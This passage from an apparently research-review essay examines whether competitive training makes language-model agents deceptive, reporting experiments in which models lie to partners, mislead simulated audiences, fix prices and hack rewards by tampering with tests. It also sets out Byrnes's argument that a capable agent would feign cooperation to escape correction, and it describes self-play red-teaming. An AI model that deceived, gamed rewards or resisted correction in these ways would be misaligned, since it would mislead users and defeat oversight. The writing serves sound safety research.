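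Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, saw a model use such skills to cheat its partner. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then both say how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the requests.

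A seven-billion-parameter model was trained on this game against a frozen model with 120 billion parameters. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and therefore that it valued the coins more. The larger model conceded, so the lie was rewarded even though the opponent never adapted. Over training, the small model's reward rose and the larger model's fell.

These results suggest that deception is worth learning when an agent's reward depends on what someone else does, and that a fixed partner is enough to create this incentive. An agent that earns its reward by selling things to people is in the same position, even if it has no competitors.

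An adapting partner could increase the risk of deception by forcing the agent to keep inventing new tricks, or reduce it by learning to distrust the agent. *Four Bridges* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, in a game where one player knows something that the others don't. When the uninformed players knew that someone among them was informed, deception fell in six of eight models, although it stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. In the transcripts, the uninformed players seemed to press harder for answers. The models had already been trained, so the result is only weak evidence about what they would have learned by training against suspicious partners.

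### Taking more than is useful

Competition can make another agent's loss valuable in itself. Suppose an agent can either earn 2 points for itself or destroy 3 points that belong to someone else. If its reward is its own score, earning brings 2 and destroying brings 0. If its reward is its own score minus the other's, earning still brings 2, but destroying now brings

0 − (−3) = 3.

A strictly zero-sum reward therefore favours the destructive action. This is harmless in chess, where the loser loses only pieces on a board, but in a simulated economy or a computer network, the agent could learn to ruin things that people want to keep. This incentive is the clearest way in which competition is riskier, since a reward that ignores the other agent's score doesn't create it.

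Agents can waste resources without any such spite, though. Piche and colleagues trained pairs of models on Trust-and-Split, rewarding each only for its own coins. The models told each other the truth about their hands, then both asked for all ten coins. Each got five, so the two received

5 × 10 = 50 and 5 × 1 = 5,

an average of 27.5. Giving all ten coins to the player who valued them more would have produced 100 and 0, an average of 50. Because hands change from round to round, both players would have gained over time from that arrangement. The models had learned to be greedy without learning to lie.

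A lone agent may also take resources from others, because money and computing power help with almost any goal. It takes them as a means to its goal, so it has no reason to destroy what it can't use, but that may matter little to the people who lose those resources.

### Escalating without a place to stop

Unlike a theorem prover, which is finished when the checker accepts its proof, an agent that has to stay ahead of an improving rival is never finished. Both may keep using more resources without gaining a lasting advantage. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) tests an economic version of this problem. Language models ran five simulated firms that sold the same product for 365 days, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. Firms could keep undercutting one another until they went bankrupt, and some models were much more prone to this than others in the same market.

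The models in that experiment already had their pricing habits when it began, so competition in use can escalate even when a developer has avoided competition in training. The same paper also reports that reinforcement learning aimed at stability produced agents that handled these markets better than leading models did. Endless striving can also arise without a contest. An agent that earns more reward for every extra pound of profit has no stopping point, whereas a chess game ends at checkmate. Under either kind of training, a developer can limit escalation by giving no extra reward once a result is good enough.

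### Competing for an audience

The best-known experiment on competition and honesty is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The title refers to a situation in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up with competitors. El and Zou trained two eight-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about the news.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played twenty people, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The first model then learned to produce the message that most of them preferred. In the version shown below, it also learned to predict their comments. El and Zou measured success by how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's messages to the original model's, so 50% would be a tie. A third model checked the messages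 for harmful content.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
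| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure that El and Zou tested, even though they had told the models to remain truthful. The exception is in the last row of the table, where Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation, so winning an audience didn't always require deceiving it. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation of products rose by 14%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss.

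The effect on buyers also appeared outside the simulation. When people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

Both messages in this experiment came from the same model, and neither could make the other's task harder, so there were no competing agents in the sense that matters here. The audience only ranked the messages, much as group-relative scoring ranks several attempts at a math problem. El and Zou also didn't test a version in which the audience rated one message at a time, so they can't show that the rivalry caused the harm.

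They do show that a model can learn to mislead people when its reward depends on human approval. This should worry advocates of grounded rewards as much as advocates of competition, because Silver and Sutton list sales and likes among the signals an agent could learn from. A sale is a real consequence of a sales pitch, but it isn't a good measure of whether the pitch was honest.

### Meeting rivals after training

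A model trained without rivals can still deceive them when it meets them later. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each model had instructions to run its business profitably, which neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false statements and less often for threats, manipulation or proposals to fix prices. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after the sender had received one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was low.

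These simulations involved no training, so the emails show how existing models behave under pressure, but not what kind of training caused that behaviour. Most developers disclose too little about their models' training for anyone to trace the behaviour back to it.

Models can also adapt to competition without changing their weights. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a bidding contest in which agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. They began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), which also studies bidding, agents often deceived even before they could adapt this way. Telling them that deception was allowed made them deceive more often but did not win them more contracts.

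### Cheating the reward without a rival

An agent trained without opponents or customers can still cheat its reward. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define reward hacking as improving a proxy reward through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the course. A coding agent can similarly tamper with the tests meant to check its work.

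Deng and colleagues studied reward hacking in training on mathematical reasoning, without competing agents. They found that a model's weights changed in new directions much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the changes to directions found in a clean run delayed the reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking is more serious in language models than in older programs because language models can reason about how people evaluate them.

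Reward hacking might also do damage beyond the task where a model learned it. El and Zou cite an experiment, led by Betley, in which models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in other settings. A model that repeatedly earns reward by cheating is also training on bad examples, since each successful cheat makes similar behaviour more likely. It may learn only to exploit a loophole in one set of tests, or more generally that cheating is acceptable.

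How easily an agent can cheat depends on the reward. A proof checker leaves little room for cheating if the statement to be proved is the right one. Incomplete software tests leave much more, and a person's reported satisfaction perhaps more still. An opponent can help prevent cheating, as when Kenton and colleagues' critic kept the solver from fooling the judge.

A good reward doesn't guarantee good goals either. An agent that plans ahead relies on what it has learned to value, which may match the reward in training but differ from it in new situations. For example, pleasure acts as a reward for people, but many avoid addictive drugs that would give them pleasure because they have developed a different goal, which is to avoid becoming addicts.

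### Letting users correct the reward

Silver and Sutton's answer to badly chosen rewards is to let users adjust them. Their proposal for a fitness assistant, described earlier, has two levels. In a simplified form, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be measurements of the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent tries to increase

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

while a separate learning process changes the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to increase the user's satisfaction. If the agent gets a user to walk so much that they sleep badly, the user complains, and the weight on steps goes down.

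They apply the same idea to a thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the agent's goal long before that happened. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They also expect experience to make agents safer in other ways. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and real-world experiments take time, which may slow down AI that improves itself.

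Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their point about time applies mainly to learning in the physical world. Time gives much less protection when an agent learns in a simulator, whether by playing against itself or proving theorems alone.

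Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience but argues that this proposal would not make it safe. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a machine that shakes it. One rewarded for good feedback could pressure the user into giving it. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish might gather money and computing power worldwide in case they proved useful.

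Byrnes thinks that neither adjusting the weights nor finding a better method for choosing among rewards would solve this, because every available setting rewards something that a capable agent could obtain in a harmful way. He calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that the problem will get harder in future systems because developers have to write those systems' reward functions in code, not in ordinary language.

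Developers already deal with reward hacking by noticing the problem, stopping the agent and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but argues that it would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle to its goal. The agent would then have a reason to appear cooperative until developers could no longer correct it. A commenter on the post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would make the problem less severe. Byrnes replies that developers will probably fix today's visible cheating without learning how to control much stronger agents.

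Silver had already argued more modestly, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that feedback about people's distress could make agents more adaptable and therefore safer. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Sutton, who replied to the post on X, has questioned in a talk why people feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he also told a conference that certain organisations and people stoke this fear because they benefit from it. He doesn't explain in either remark how to write a reward that a capable agent couldn't exploit. Byrnes points out that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself makes detailed arguments about AIs that don't exist yet.

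Byrnes's criticism succeeds against the claim that adjustable rewards would reliably steer an agent. His prediction that the agent would instead be indifferent to human life is less conclusive, because it depends on how the agent learns and what it has learned before. He accepts that current language models get much of their apparent kindness from imitating people. His argument therefore applies most directly to a system that learns without human data, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence plans to build, and less directly to a model that starts with human text and then learns from results. Byrnes doesn't mention rivals, so leaving them out of training would not answer his argument.

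To correct a system, users also need to understand it. Hughes and colleagues count a system as open-ended only while its observers can still learn from what it produces. If a system made discoveries faster than people could learn about them, it would no longer meet that condition for human observers, and their feedback would no longer guide it reliably. This could happen with a single artificial scientist or a population of competing agents.

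### Opponents that make a model safer

People who try to misuse a language model adapt to its defences, so in this case training against an opponent resembles the conditions of use. Developers look for weaknesses by attacking their own models, which is called red-teaming. They usually collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them and repeat the process, so the defence lags behind new attacks.

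Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead have one model learn both sides together. They call the method Self-RedTeam, and each round works as follows:

1. In the attacking role, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to provoke the wrong response.
2. In the defending role, it sees only the rewritten request and answers or refuses.
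3. A separate classifier judges whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite.

The harmless requests matter because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. Smaller rewards keep the output in the right format and discourage the attacker from changing a request's intent.

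Liu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained defender would be safe by the standard of its reward model. Suppose refusing always scores 0 and unsafe answers score below 0. The defender can guarantee itself 0 by refusing every request, so its average score in a Nash equilibrium can't be lower than that. If any request still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that request every time and push the average below 0. So in equilibrium, no request draws an unsafe answer.

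Real training may stop far short of an equilibrium, as the attacks on KataGo showed. The proof also relies on the reward model to recognise harm, so it doesn't cover harms that the model misses. Even so, in experiments across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam reduced the success of attacks by up to 95% in models that had already had safety training. An attacker facing a fixed defender settled into a few repeated patterns, while Self-RedTeam found attacks that were 17.8% more varied. Defenders that trained on a fixed set of attacks were less robust.

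*GPT-Red* (2026) reports similar dynamics on a larger scale, with an attacking model and a varied group of defenders learning at the same time. The attacker found a weakness, the defenders learned to resist it, and the attacker switched to other attacks. Self-play also made defenders more robust in tests outside their training. Training against several defenders produced more varied attacks than training against one.

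Like most of the proposer-solver experiments, these results support training against opponents that adapt, but they don't isolate the effect of opposed rewards. Training improves the attacker as well as the defender. In Self-RedTeam, the same model learns both skills, so a developer should test how well the finished model can attack before releasing it. If the attacker is a separate model, the developer can avoid this problem by keeping it private.

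### Training agents to cooperate

Piche and colleagues rewarded both agents with the sum of their scores instead of rewarding each for its own coins. The agents then earned an average of 49.9 in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But they cooperated unconditionally, which made them easy to exploit. When they played against agents trained on their own individual scores, they received only 17.5 while their opponents received 50.6.

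A method called Advantage Alignment did better by teaching agents to return the treatment they received. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Leaving out the discount that gives recent rounds more influence, the method reinforces each action in proportion to

own advantage now + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage now),

where β sets the strength of the second term. Suppose β is 0.5 and an action gives the other agent an advantage of 3. If the agent's own past advantages add up to 2, the second term is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, so training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −2, the term is −3, and training discourages it.

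These agents averaged 41.6 with copies of themselves. Against greedy agents they received 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0, so they lost much less than the unconditional cooperators had. A new model that trained against a fixed copy of one of these agents learned to cooperate, because exploiting the copy brought no benefit. The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs on a different family of models failed.

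Agents that cooperate with each other can still harm everyone else. Two shops that agree to raise their prices are cooperating at their customers' expense, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* cites an experiment in which AI sellers learned to coordinate prices this way. Developers therefore need to ask whose welfare the shared reward includes. A cooperative setting doesn't ensure honesty either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents lied about whether they intended to cooperate.

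Honesty, like deception, can carry over between settings. In *Four Bridges*, a method that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty reduced deception in the game, and pushing harder reduced it further. Its developers had built the method using situations where a model reports about itself, with no game involved.

### An experiment that would settle more

No experiment seems to have held the task and computing budget fixed, varied only the competition, and then tested the models' honesty and cooperation on other tasks. Piche and colleagues come closest, using the same game and algorithm and changing only whose scores determined the reward. But they measured behavior in the games the agents had trained on, where agents rewarded for the total score became more generous, as one would expect. He and colleagues measured honesty outside the games and also trained a version of their model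 by self-play, but they compared the two versions only on how well they played.

A better experiment could start with several copies of one model and train them all on a negotiation game such as Trust-and-Split, for the same number of rounds, under four conditions:

- Two agents adapt, and each earns the sum of both scores.
- Two agents adapt, and each earns its own score.
- Two agents adapt, and each earns its own score minus the other's.
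- One agent adapts, with the same reward as in the previous condition, against frozen opponents saved at regular intervals from that condition's training.

The frozen opponents would give the lone learner nearly the same variety of play without a rival that adapts to it. The researchers would then give every model the same tests: conversations in which it has a reason to hide bad news, joint tasks with unfamiliar partners, and programming problems with flawed tests that it could exploit. A more capable model might deceive more successfully whatever its training, so the researchers should compare models of similar general ability.

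The tests would have to be large. If about 47% of a model's answers are false, as in He and colleagues' model after imitation, then two independent sets of 290 conversations can reliably detect only differences larger than about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.47 × 0.53 / 290) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points. More conversations would make smaller differences visible, but they wouldn't reveal how much the result varies between training runs. With two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs ending differently from the rest, each condition would need perhaps ten runs or more.

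If agents with opposed rewards became less honest than agents that shared a reward, opposition would be a risk in its own right. Training one agent against frozen opponents would then test whether the risk depends on the opponents learning too. If that agent became just as dishonest as agents whose opponents keep learning, freezing the opponents would not make training safer, and a developer would have to change the reward for beating them.
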